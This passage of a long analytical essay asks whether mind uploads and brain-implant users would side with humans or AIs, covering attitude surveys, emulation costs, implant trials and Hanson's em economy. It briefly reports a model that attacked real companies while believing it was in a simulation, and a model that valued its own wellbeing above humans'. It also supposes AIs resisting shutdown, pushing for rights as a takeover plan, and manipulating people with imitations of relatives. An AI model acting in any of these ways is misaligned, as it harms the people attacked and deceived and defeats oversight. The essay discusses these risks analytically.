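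On Yudkowsky's account, in which AIs make deals that humans cannot check, uploads might end up on the AIs' side of the line. Whoever holds an upload's file could put copies of it through a thousand staged temptations and count how often they betrayed someone. Nobody can test a pensioner this way, so of the five parties, the pensioner might be the one whose promises the others found hardest to check. That would support the third view, that unaugmented humans are the isolated group, even if every other party wished the pensioner well.

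Dependence probably matters most when a conflict is sudden and supplies are short, because no one has time to examine anyone else. In the standoff over the power stations, the upload's servers might run on a grid that humans still control, while the worker's implant gets its updates from an AI-run firm. The upload would then have a strong reason to side with the humans and the worker with the AIs, which is the opposite of what the tissue test would suggest.

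## Evidence on whom people and AI models treat as their own

People may reject an upload that wants to side with humanity. If most people refused to accept uploads or augmented people as their own, that could create a dividing line regardless of which test philosophers preferred. Psychologists and pollsters have asked people how they feel about such beings, and other researchers have given AI models comparable choices.

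### A scientist who uploads himself

The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues have run several studies using the same short story. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy how each one works to a computer. When they have copied the last one, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Readers then rate statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

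Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, gave versions of this story to 952 people: 268 Americans online, 381 visitors to a public library in Finland, and 303 people they reached through Finnish student associations. Those who cared about purity (norms of decency and chastity) condemned the scientist more. So did people who were easily disgusted by sex, but disgust at dirt and disease made no difference. Science fiction fans were more approving. In the student sample, purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction together accounted for only about 9% of the variation in people's judgments.

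In one of the library experiments, the scientist's mind ended up in a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, depending on the version. Approval did not differ significantly between versions, and Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people object to the transfer itself rather than the destination. If so, a humanlike body alone would not make people accept an upload. But each version had only about 40 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

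They also report that people who condemn suicide approved of uploading more, and infer that readers do not see uploading as a way of dying. But as they describe their scale, a high score meant accepting suicide, which would reverse the finding. Whether readers see uploading as dying matters because anyone who thinks the scientist died will probably regard the upload as an impostor.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) used the same story with 1,007 adults from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among believers. All three averages were near the midpoint of the scale, and they differed by at most 0.67 points.

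Using the same data collection, Laakasuo et al. (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, found that approval was associated with Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, but not with psychopathy. They suggest that people with antisocial personalities might be disproportionately likely to upload themselves. If so, the first uploads' personalities would give other people a reason to distrust them, regardless of what uploads are made of. But approving of a character in a story is weak evidence that someone would volunteer for a procedure that destroys their brain.

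All these studies measure what people think of the scientist's decision. Someone can condemn a decision and still accept the person who results from it, as many opponents of IVF accept children conceived that way. The 2023 study also used a story in which the body dies, so that participants wouldn't have to consider two copies of one mind. People might be much less accepting of an upload that ran as a hundred copies.

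### Digital humans and chimpanzees

In another experiment, this one about uploads themselves, researchers told 400 Americans to imagine computer simulations of human beings, complete in body and brain, with exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. Participants rated these "digital humans" and chimpanzees from 0 to 100, where 100 meant equal to a typical human. Each participant then discussed either digital humans or chimpanzees with the language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue that harming such a being was as bad as harming a person. Afterwards participants could change their ratings.

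| Average rating | Chimpanzees, before | Chimpanzees, after | Digital humans, before | Digital humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 80.3 |
| Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| How bad it is to harm one | 83.9 | 87.6 | 44.4 | 56.9 |

People thought digital humans were more intelligent than chimpanzees but that harming them was only about half as bad as harming chimpanzees. This fits Bryan Caplan's claim that most people would not see uploads as human. Participants seem to have given the lower harm ratings because they did not believe what the researchers had told them about digital humans' suffering. A rating ten points higher for the capacity to suffer went with a rating about six and a half points higher for harm. Many people might therefore come to care about an upload that convinced them it could feel. But causation could also run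 the other way, since people who dislike the idea of uploads have a motive to deny that uploads suffer.

The conversation with GPT-4o raised the harm rating for digital humans by 12.5 points, a large change for four exchanges. But participants could easily guess which answer the researchers wanted, and the researchers think this explains some or much of the change. Opponents of uploads would also have an obvious reason to object if AIs did the persuading.

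People disagreed widely around the average of 44. The standard deviation was 36 points, compared with 22 for chimpanzees, so many people must have thought harming a digital human was almost as bad as harming anyone else, and many others must have thought it hardly mattered. If reactions to real uploads varied as much, some humans would treat them as family and others would treat them as software.

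### Implants that restore and implants that enhance

Opinion about augmented people seems to depend on whether their abilities exceed the normal human level. In *Human or Robot?*, Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) studied products that improve mental abilities. Participants dehumanised people who used them to rise above the normal level, denying them emotional ability and likening them to robots. They did not dehumanise people who used the same products to recover a lost ability.

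The Pew Research Center found a similar contrast when it surveyed 10,260 US adults in November 2021. Only 13% thought widespread use of brain chips to process information faster would be a good idea for society, while 56% called it a bad idea. But 77% favoured chips that would let paralysed people move. Opinion was evenly split on editing a baby's genes to greatly reduce the risk of serious disease, with 30% calling it a good idea, 30% a bad idea and most of the rest unsure.

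When Pew asked people whether they would want the chip themselves, 78% said no. In a 2016 survey of 4,726 adults, 66% said they would not want a similar device. Because the two surveys worded the question differently, we can't safely conclude that opposition has grown, but there is no sign that people were warming to the idea.

A worker who gets an implant after a stroke might keep everyone's sympathy until a software update makes them faster than their coworkers. Castelo and colleagues' evidence suggests that other people might then begin to see the worker as a machine, even though neither the worker's body nor the device had changed. This resembles the third view, that unaugmented humans would become the isolated group, except that here the unaugmented exclude the augmented. If the unaugmented are the majority, the augmented would be isolated first.

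People might also look up to augmented people. In *Served by a cyborg*, Hess, Mende and colleagues ran three studies on how customers react to service staff whose technology takes them beyond natural human limits, examining both "superhumanization" and dehumanisation. Being seen as superhuman would not necessarily make augmented people safer. The psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues found that groups seen as competent but cold tend to attract envy, and people can be quick to turn on those they envy when times are hard.

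### Respect for sentient AIs, and a ban on making them

Americans are fairly sympathetic to AIs that can feel, but most oppose building them. In the 2023 wave of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for them, while 62% wanted to ban their development, up from 58% in 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 66% support for a ban in late 2024, in a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults.

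These answers are consistent, because someone may want a ban to prevent AIs from suffering. But an upload would presumably be sentient if it worked properly, and a court could decide that a ban on sentient AI covers uploads. Voters who had only chatbots in mind might then have banned people from living on as uploads.

Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, and only 57% backed the ban. These respondents also expressed less moral concern for AIs and saw less risk from them. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained hardly any of the gap in moral concern, so researchers could not easily correct for it.

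This makes the approval of uploading in the 2023 study less reliable, since its participants also came from Prolific. In Pauketat and colleagues' comparison, 36% of Prolific users were atheist, agnostic or of no religion, compared with 22% of the representative sample. People who believe in an afterlife approve of uploading less, so the general public probably approves of it less than the average of about 4.2 suggests.

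Moral concern for AIs and fear of them also have partly separate causes. In four experiments with 2,702 people, researchers described an AI as sentient, as autonomous, as both or as neither. Calling it sentient did more to raise moral concern, while calling it autonomous did more to make people feel threatened. People might therefore sympathize with an obedient AI that could feel, without fearing it much. An upload would have feelings and make its own decisions, so the same people might pity it and also want to keep it away from critical infrastructure such as power stations.

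### Whether AI models prefer AIs

Language models seem to favour text written by other language models. In *AI–AI bias*, Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products, scientific papers and films from short descriptions, some written by people and some by a language model. In the product test with descriptions by GPT-4, the models preferred the machine-written description nearly nine times in ten, while human raters preferred it a little over a third of the time. The gap was smaller for papers and films. The human ratings make it less likely that the machine-written text was simply better.

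This bias favors AI-written text and need not involve any loyalty to AIs. Nobody told the models who had written each version, and they gave up nothing by choosing the AI's. A human shopkeeper could benefit from the bias by having an AI rewrite the shop's advertisements, whereas an AI that was loyal to other AIs would care that the shopkeeper was human, whoever had written the advertisements.

The bias could still divide people. If AIs screen job applications and choose suppliers, people who write without AI help will lose work to human-AI teams, even though the AIs are not selecting against humans as a group. This is a small, present-day version of the third view.

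Zongwei Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Will LLM-Powered Agents Bias Against Humans?*, came closer to testing loyalty. They assigned AI agents to arbitrary groups and had them divide rewards between members of their own group and outsiders. The agents favoured their own group, as people tend to do when psychologists run this long-established experiment. The bias weakened when the researchers described some of the outsiders as human. They suggest that the models have learned a norm of treating humans well, which applies only when an agent believes a real human is present. They could bring back the bias against humans by tampering with the agents' stored beliefs about whom they were dealing with.

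A human label does change how these agents behave, and it helps the humans. But this protection depends on the agent believing that it is dealing with a human. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real companies while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation, and an agent that doubts whether anyone on the other end is human might be just as careless. Uploads would be particularly exposed, because an agent may not apply the norm at all to an upload that contacts it over a network and truthfully says that it runs on a server.

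A less reassuring study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), reports that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. The researchers inferred these values by making models choose between many pairs of outcomes. But a model that must pick one of two options can't say that it has no opinion, and its choices between imaginary outcomes may have little to do with how it behaves when doing real tasks. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and developers have changed their training since.

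Neither of these, nor the experiments with shared budgets and bookings, put an agent in a struggle over who controls it. An agent that mildly prefers humans might still join other AIs if people were about to shut it down, and one that mildly prefers AIs might stay loyal to a user it had served for years.

### Caviola on a quarrel among humans

Lucius Caviola, who studies attitudes towards digital minds, thinks AIs could set humans against each other. In *AI rights will divide us*, Caviola argues that AIs will seem sentient long before anyone can prove whether they are. Experts may not settle the matter, since in a survey of philosophers that Caviola cites, 39% considered it possible for future AIs to be conscious and 27% considered it implausible.

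People would then have strong motives to support or oppose rights for AIs. Some will have AI friends or partners and will want to protect them. Companies that own AI workers stand to gain trillions of dollars, which they would lose if the AIs owned themselves. People who worry about safety may see freedom for AIs as a step towards human disempowerment. Letting AIs vote would raise the stakes further, because anyone able to copy an AI could create more voters. The AIs might join the debate, and some might argue for rights as part of a plan to take over.

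Caviola considers a civil war over AI rights very unlikely but finds some parallels with the American Civil War disturbing. The end of slavery cost the southern elite much of its wealth and turned the electorate in some states from entirely white to mostly black, so money and power were at stake as well as morality. By contrast, abortion has divided Americans for decades without causing a war, and the women's rights movement in Western countries succeeded largely without violence. Caviola also describes how the dispute could become international. If the United States gave its AIs more rights than China did and fell behind as a result, American hawks would treat the AI rights movement as a threat to national security.

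Caviola's 2026 revision, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, keeps the central prediction and cites newer evidence that experts and the public already disagree. It adds that the mismatch between how AIs work internally and how human they seem will worsen the dispute.

If Caviola is right, the line would divide humanity, as it does in de Garis's war between Cosmists and Terrans. Friends of the AIs would side with AIs, and probably with uploads, against everyone else. The line might also divide the AIs. Caviola expects people to care about the companions they talk to and neglect the far larger number of AIs that work out of sight, much as they love dogs and eat pigs. Companions could then win protection while a company's hidden agents still had none, and the two groups would no longer share a grievance.

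The surveys support the prediction of disagreement better than the prediction of conflict. Respondents can support legal rights for sentient AIs without giving anything up, and perhaps very few of the 38% who did so in 2023 would change their vote over it, let alone fight. The size of the committed minority matters because there would be no united human side if a third of humans stood by AIs in a crisis, whereas if only one in a thousand did, the conflict would look very much like humans against AIs.

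People who disagree about AI consciousness could still agree on policy. Caviola notes that campaigners for AI rights could support slower development to prevent suffering, and campaigners for AI safety could support it to prevent a takeover.

### Opinions about beings nobody has met

People don't always act on the opinions they give. PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* reports that Caviola and others found that people refuse to harm AIs in economic games even when they explicitly believe the AIs are not conscious. Many of these people might still say in a survey that an AI's interests don't matter.

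The sociologist Richard LaPiere found a larger gap between what people said and what they did in the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was common in the United States. He travelled across the country with a Chinese couple and visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, only one of which turned them away. When he later wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that replied said no. The comparison is imperfect, since the couple had a white professor with them and the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk. Still, it is easier to refuse a group in general than two polite people who have arrived in person.

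Meeting uploads might soften opinions in the same way, especially among people who had known the original person. It could also harden them if the first uploads took jobs or bought up housing. The people who rated digital humans at 44 out of 100 had never met one, since none existed yet, so their ratings may not predict how they would treat one.

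## Whether uploads and brain implants will arrive in time to matter

People's opinions of uploads will matter only if uploads exist while humans and AIs are settling who controls what. The first premise of the argument from hybrids, that they will fill the gap between humans and AIs, therefore has to come true during that period. If control is settled in 2030, for example, uploads first created in 2090 will be too late to hold the two camps together.

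### What an upload still requires

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They report great progress since 2008 in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and building models, but each step still faces a serious obstacle.

Recording neurons shows how they behave, which a wiring diagram alone does not. Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Electrodes can time each spike, but they sample a few thousand neurons at most. Calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow under a microscope, covers up to about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it usually takes one to thirty pictures a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes of many neurons. Nobody has recorded single spikes from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts,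 with slower methods, have covered about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and roughly half the neurons of *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302.

Physical limits will probably prevent whole-brain recording in mammals for the foreseeable future. A human upload would therefore depend on inferring what most neurons do from their structure, using rules learned from small animals. Nobody can do this reliably yet.

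Mapping is easier in one respect, because preserved tissue can be imaged slowly. The original connectome of *C. elegans*, from 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion, more than a quarter of annual US GDP.

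The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen 165-fold in about forty years, halving roughly every five and a half years. It would have to halve 13 more times, to just over one cent, for a map of a human brain to cost $1 billion. That would take about 70 years at the old pace. For it to happen in ten years, the cost would have to halve every nine months.

Even $100 may be too low for mammals. Their neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, so people spend longer correcting the software's tracings. Each neuron also requires slicing and photographing more tissue. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, while researchers identified only about 16,000 cells in a similar block of human cortex. But the latest AI tracing software has cut the most important errors at least tenfold, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it has already made proofreading about as cheap as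 imaging.

That human block is less than a millionth of a brain, and its makers have fully checked 104 of its neurons.

Computer hardware looks like a smaller problem. A simplified model of a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory. At the same amount per neuron, a human brain would need about 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, the combined memory of 4,500 to 9,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips. Large AI data centres have many more chips than that, although passing signals between them quickly enough would be hard. Modellers mostly lack data about real brains. Wiring data alone is not enough, since researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and their models still reproduce only particular behaviours.

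### The fruit fly of March 2026

Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, says it has already uploaded an animal. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, by its chief executive (Andregg, 2026), describes a model of a fly's brain that steers a simulated body. In the company's video, the simulated fly walks, grooms itself and feeds.

Eon took three things from an existing map of a real fly's brain: which neurons connect, how many synapses join them, and which neurons excite or inhibit others. It gave every neuron the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Under this rule, a neuron adds up incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold.

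The body came from a separate project and already had software for walking and grooming. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, coordinate the legs. Eon's map covered only the brain, so the team picked a few neurons that carry commands towards the body and linked them by hand to the ready-made movements. Signals from the brain model could make the body go forward, turn or groom, but the body's own software controlled how it carried out those movements.

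Andregg reports "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining what Eon measured. The figure could mean that the fly chose the right action in 91% of prepared situations, or something quite different.

Many neuroscientists objected to the word "upload", as did people who want uploading to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that such a body would turn almost any signal, even random noise, into something that looked like a fly's behaviour. The simulated world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The flickering brain activity in the video came from a separate model of the fly's visual system and had little to do with how the fly moved.

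The foundation would instead check whether activity inside the model matches activity in a living fly, for example in the neurons that act as its compass, and whether the model carries the memories of one individual. An easier first test would be to shuffle the connections at random and run the demonstration again. If the fly still walked and groomed convincingly, one could learn very little about the brain model from the 91% figure.

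Andregg acknowledges that the model's connections never change, so the fly cannot form long-term memories. This makes the model a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard. It is still useful engineering because it shows that simple parts can form a loop from sensing to acting.

In September 2026 an international team filled one of the gaps by publishing a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, still joined through an intact neck. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the map covers 166,700 neurons. It is the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Modellers can now follow signals from a fly's eyes to the nerves that drive its legs, with less need to connect the two by hand.

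Even with AI tracing the neurons, the map took 44 person-years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron. At that rate, a mouse brain would take over 18,000 person-years and a human brain nearly 23 million.

The map also shows why getting a high percentage of neurons right might not be enough for an upload. Just under 5% of the male fly's neurons are absent in females or differ from theirs, but these neurons are concentrated in regions involved in decisions and help males and females respond differently to the same stimuli. An upload could similarly match 95% of a person's neurons but love or trust different people, and whom it loves or trusts matters most for predicting which side it would take in a conflict.

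### Implants in people

Brain implants are much further along than uploads, but their users are patients recovering lost abilities. In October 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, released early results from a speech trial called VOICE. One participant had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Within a week of first using the implant, this person could produce 75 words a minute by trying to speak, with about one word in 17 wrong. According to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), the company plans to enrol about six people and will judge the trial mainly on safety.

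*让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江, 2026) points out that Neuralink has not made clear whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak. It also notes that university teams had already reached similar speeds. In 2023, a Stanford team reported 62 words a minute, with almost a quarter of the words wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reported 78.

A trial at the University of California, Davis, is better evidence that people can use such a device in daily life. A man with ALS used his implant at home almost every day for nearly two years, for more than 3,800 hours in total. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and 92% of them were at least mostly correct (赵, 2026, *在家也能用的脑机装置问世*). His carers could run the system without the researchers, and he was able to work full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99%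 accuracy*).

Another American company, Paradromics, gave its speech implant to its first long-term user in June 2026. By September she was choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone. The company did not report how fast she could speak with the implant.

China was the first country to approve an implant of this kind for sale. On 13 March 2026, its regulator cleared NEO, which helps people with spinal injuries grasp things using a powered glove. The first commercial operation followed in July, according to 王 (2026), *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*. By 5 December, surgeons had completed 14 such operations, and about 120 people in China had lived with some kind of brain-computer implant for over a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum*. In NEO's follow-up study, 81.3% of participants could use their arms significantly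 better a year after surgery, even without the glove. Another Chinese company, StairMed, has enabled three people with quadriplegia to control a cursor, and one of them now works in online-shopping logistics, according to Liu and Zhang (2026), *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work*.

Neuralink has implanted devices in more than 30 people. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to run a larger trial, of the kind companies need before they can apply to sell a device. The agency has not approved the implant itself, as Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

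Neuralink's participants and the Chinese patients together number about 150. If that number doubled every year, it would reach a million in about 13 years. These devices mainly read the brain, and none makes its wearer cleverer than a healthy person or lets an AI put thoughts into the wearer's head.

Some companies hope to reach more people by avoiding surgery on brain tissue. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped found Merge Labs, which raised about $250 million in January 2026 and wants to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound. It was then a research company with no device in patients. Aleph promotes a similar approach in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), arguing that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph competes with electrode makers, so it has an interest in a low figure, but electrodes do capture only a tiny part of the brain. Aleph's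 method tracks blood flow, which takes seconds to respond when neurons fire. It may show much more of the brain than electrodes do, but it will struggle to follow fast signals.

### Whether merging would keep people relevant

Musk and Altman have both argued that people could merge with AI to avoid being left behind. Vance's *The Merge* describes merging as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Musk argues that people can get information out only by speaking or typing, and that a much faster link to the brain would let them keep up with machines. Altman, in a 2017 essay also called "The Merge", argued that two species competing for dominance would come into conflict, and that merging was probably the best outcome. He thought merging could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a very close friendship with a chatbot.

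The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a strong reason to doubt Musk's version in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other activities, including speaking and solving a Rubik's cube. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so nearly all of it is lost between perception and action.

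Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits a second through a brain implant, so a telephone would work just as well. If they are right, people are slow mainly because of how they think, and typing faster would make little difference.

By the same measure, Neuralink's 75 words a minute is about 6 bits a second, and ordinary conversation is about 13. The best speech implants would therefore have to roughly double in speed to match healthy speakers. An AI that writes 100 words a second produces about 500 bits a second, and its owner can run thousands of copies.

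The estimate covers only deliberate choices, but a brain contains much other information that might be useful. An implant might detect a surgeon's unease before the surgeon could put it into words. Paradromics has found distinct patterns of brain activity when its participant attempts speech and when she only imagines it. Devices that read such signals could make people more valuable to AIs as a source of information, but they would not give people more control over AIs and could easily reduce the control they have.

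A slow person can also steer a fast machine. At 10 bits a second, someone can pick one of about a thousand options every second, and heads of government run countries by choosing among options that other people have prepared. This already works without an implant, but it depends on the options being presented honestly. In the three-person firm, each agent gets about half a minute of human attention a day, which at 10 bits a second is enough for fewer than 60 words of instruction. An implant would change that limit only if it changed how fast its wearer thinks.

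A future device might let its wearer keep up with AIs by taking over part of the thinking. It would have to take over most of it, because the brain's share would still be slow. If the device did 99% of the reasoning and its maker could update it at will, the wearer would be relying on reasoning that the maker controlled. Such a person might stay rich and well informed, but unaugmented humans could not be sure of their support.

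An upload could avoid the limit in a different way, because the whole mind would speed up. At a hundred times human speed, it would act on about 1,000 bits a second and still do all its own thinking. This speed is part of Andregg's case for uploading, which he says would let people "keep up with AI". Uploads could therefore keep pace with AIs better than other hybrids could, but they are also the furthest from existing.

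### Three orders of arrival

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" in November 2026. The update's forecasters all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

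These dates may be too early, since the forecast had changed sharply in a short time and could change back. But even if it were ten years too early, uploads would still come too late. If mapping costs kept falling at the old pace, mapping a human brain would still cost over $2 trillion in 2036, and mapping is only one of the three steps. A delay would make more difference for implants. If the number of people with implants doubled every year, it would reach about 150,000 by then, most of them presumably patients.

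Uploads would probably come before highly capable AI only if governments held AI back for decades or progress in AI stalled. Some people would welcome that order, since the first minds to outpace ordinary humans would then have human memories and motives. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that this order involves two dangerous transitions, first to uploads and then to AI more capable than the uploads. If AI came first and went well, it could help to manage uploading safely, so there might be only one dangerous transition.

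Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI arriving first would bring a 25% risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of uploads would bring a 10% risk. If uploads came first and did nothing to make AI safer, the total risk would be 32.5%. For uploads to lower the total risk, they would have to cut the later risk from AI by more than a third, to below about 17%. This could happen if uploads did years of safety research in a few months. But uploads could also work for companies racing to build AI, which might cancel the benefit.

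Bostrom also worried that research on uploads might produce AI loosely modelled on the brain before it produced any uploads. Eon's plans show why this is plausible. One of the three uses Andregg lists for emulation is to discover the algorithms for intelligence that evolution produced, and a company could start selling those long before it could upload a person.

**AI first.** If the AI Futures Project is roughly right, any struggle for control in the next few years will involve no uploads and only a few hundred or a few thousand people with implants. Most of those people will be severely disabled and will depend on companies to maintain their implants. The dispute over land and power stations would therefore mainly involve the pensioner, the three-person firm and the autonomous AI.

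This considerably weakens the argument from hybrids, because its first premise would then rest almost entirely on human-AI teams, the only hybrids that are already numerous. This also weakens the third view in its original form, because augmented people could not leave everyone else behind if hardly anyone had been augmented. Instead, people who owned or worked with the best AIs would leave the others behind.

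If AI could do most research, the old pace of progress would be a poor guide, and uploads might follow AI by years instead of decades. AI proofreaders could replace the 23 million years of human labour. If AI also made the economy double every year, $8.6 trillion would be less than 1% of annual output after five years.

Some of the work would still take time. A human brain is roughly 1.4 million cubic millimetres in volume. If a microscope needed a month for each cubic millimetre, imaging one brain in a year would take nearly 120,000 microscopes. AI could design faster microscopes, but someone would still have to build them. Researchers would also need many experiments on living animals to learn how brain structure determines behaviour, and greater intelligence would not shorten the weeks a mouse takes to grow up.

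If advanced AI arrived before uploads, whoever controlled the AIs would decide whether to build uploads, whom to copy and how faithful the copies had to be. An aligned AI might make careful copies for people who asked for them, but a misaligned AI would have little reason to. If it wanted to win over someone's relatives, a rough imitation trained on the person's messages might be enough. Genuine uploads could still affect later conflicts, but others would already be in control when they arrived.

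A faithful emulation of a mouse brain would be a good early sign that uploads were coming sooner than past progress suggests. Mapping the brain at today's cost per neuron would take about $7 billion, which a large AI company could afford. To be convincing, the emulation would have to learn a new maze as the original mouse would have, with its neurons firing in matching patterns.

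## Whether uploads would protect or dispossess ordinary humans

Uploads might defend other humans, whom they would remember as family and neighbours, or they might take everything those humans own. Most writing on this assumes that many uploads will arrive before other AI can do most jobs. That order now looks unlikely, but much of the reasoning about speed, copying and property applies to any fast digital minds living alongside people.

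Robin Hanson has worked out such a world in the most detail. *If Uploads Come First* (1994) contains an early version, and *The Age of Em* (2016) expands it into a model of a whole society.

### An economy of copies

Hanson assumes that ems (his word for uploads) are cheap to make, and that anyone with the file and a computer can copy them and run them at different speeds. He also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, and that other AI software is less than halfway to human abilities. He then applies ordinary economics to this scenario.

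Suppose an em accountant can earn $50 an hour and the computer it runs on costs $1 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so firms keep making copies until the wage falls nearly to the cost of the computer. Hanson estimates that once competing ems come from about 1,000 scanned people and engineers have found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of that cost. A biological accountant could not buy food on such a wage. Humans could not move to jobs that ems do badly either, because ems are so similar to humans that if they are better at some jobs, they are probably better at most, as Hanson says in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016).

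Employers would copy the best workers they could find. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. At any moment, most uploads would be copies that do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire.

In Hanson's scenario, running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much, and the typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. A calendar month feels to it like 83 years. The economy doubles every month, which an em would experience as one doubling in a lifetime. Humans would see it become about 4,000 times larger in a year. Bryan Caplan calls this growth rate Hanson's "single craziest claim", arguing that zoning laws, scarce materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks would get in the way.

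Humans own everything at the start, so as a group they become very rich. If $1,000 of shares kept pace with the economy, it would be worth $4 million after a year. But a person who owned nothing would have no wage either. Hanson advises ensuring everyone has assets or insurance before ems arrive. Otherwise, the em economy would ruin a great many people even if ems stole nothing.

### Why ems might leave humans their property

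Workers today could overpower the retired and take their houses and savings, but they rarely try. Hanson thinks this is partly because doing so would destabilize the legal and financial system that workers also rely on, and partly because workers have parents and friends among the retired. He hopes ems will spare humans for the same reasons, provided that ems use the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or closely connected ones, and keep many direct social ties with humans. Caplan quotes the passage, including these conditions, in his 2016 Econlib review of the book.

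Workers also expect to retire one day, whereas ems do not expect to become human. But ems do expect to retire to a slower speed, after perhaps a century of experience has made their minds too inflexible to compete. The money that runs a typical working em for a day would run a retired one at human speed for almost three years. These slow retirees would be about as easy to rob as humans, so they would want the same legal protection.

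Hanson had made a similar argument about robots in *Prefer Law To Values*. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would want, most preferred weak, short-lived ones. They also said that if he became a robot himself, he should lose all human privileges. This fits the low ratings that survey participants gave digital humans. Hanson thought the students should choose robots as they would choose a country to retire in, where it matters more that the locals respect your property than that they share your values.

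In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace suggests why the strong might keep obeying such a law once they no longer needed the weak. She treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to rob others. Anyone who wants the majority to rob a minority has to recruit that majority, and each person they approach may report them. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so people who would gain from it have to worry about being the next victims.

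A simple calculation shows how strong that worry must be to deter ems from seizing human wealth. Suppose humans own a share *s* of all wealth, and ems seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each em's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If the precedent creates a chance *p* that an em later loses everything, the em gains on average only if *p* is less than *s*. If humans own 90% of all wealth, it takes a 90% chance of later losing everything to deter an em, but if humans own only 5%, a 5% chance is enough.

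Hanson expects humans to get richer while their share of total wealth falls. If he is right, the temptation to rob them is greatest at the beginning, when their share is largest, but humans will also still run most of the courts and armies then.

Grace worries most about an obvious boundary between the robbers and their victims. Ems could then treat humans as a special case and be confident that nobody would go on to rob slow ems or small clans, which makes *p* small. A clear boundary also gives ems a Schelling point (an option that people converge on because it stands out), so each em can guess whom the others will support without risking a conversation about it. Grace therefore thinks humans might be safer among "a vast range of different robots and robot-human amalgams". Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* similarly recommends that humans and robots live intermingled and settle disputes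 through the same institutions.

Even entirely selfish hybrids could protect ordinary humans, as long as their presence made it hard to tell who else would be robbed if humans were. This seems to me a better argument for hybrids than the hope that they will feel affection for humans.

Ems would probably feel personal affection for few humans. If most ems were copies of a thousand people, and each of those people had 50 relatives and close friends, about 50,000 humans would have a personal connection to the em population. That is one person in 160,000, though a few of them might have a billion devoted em brothers. Even those ties would be hard to maintain, because a typical em would experience 19 years between weekly phone calls from a sister.

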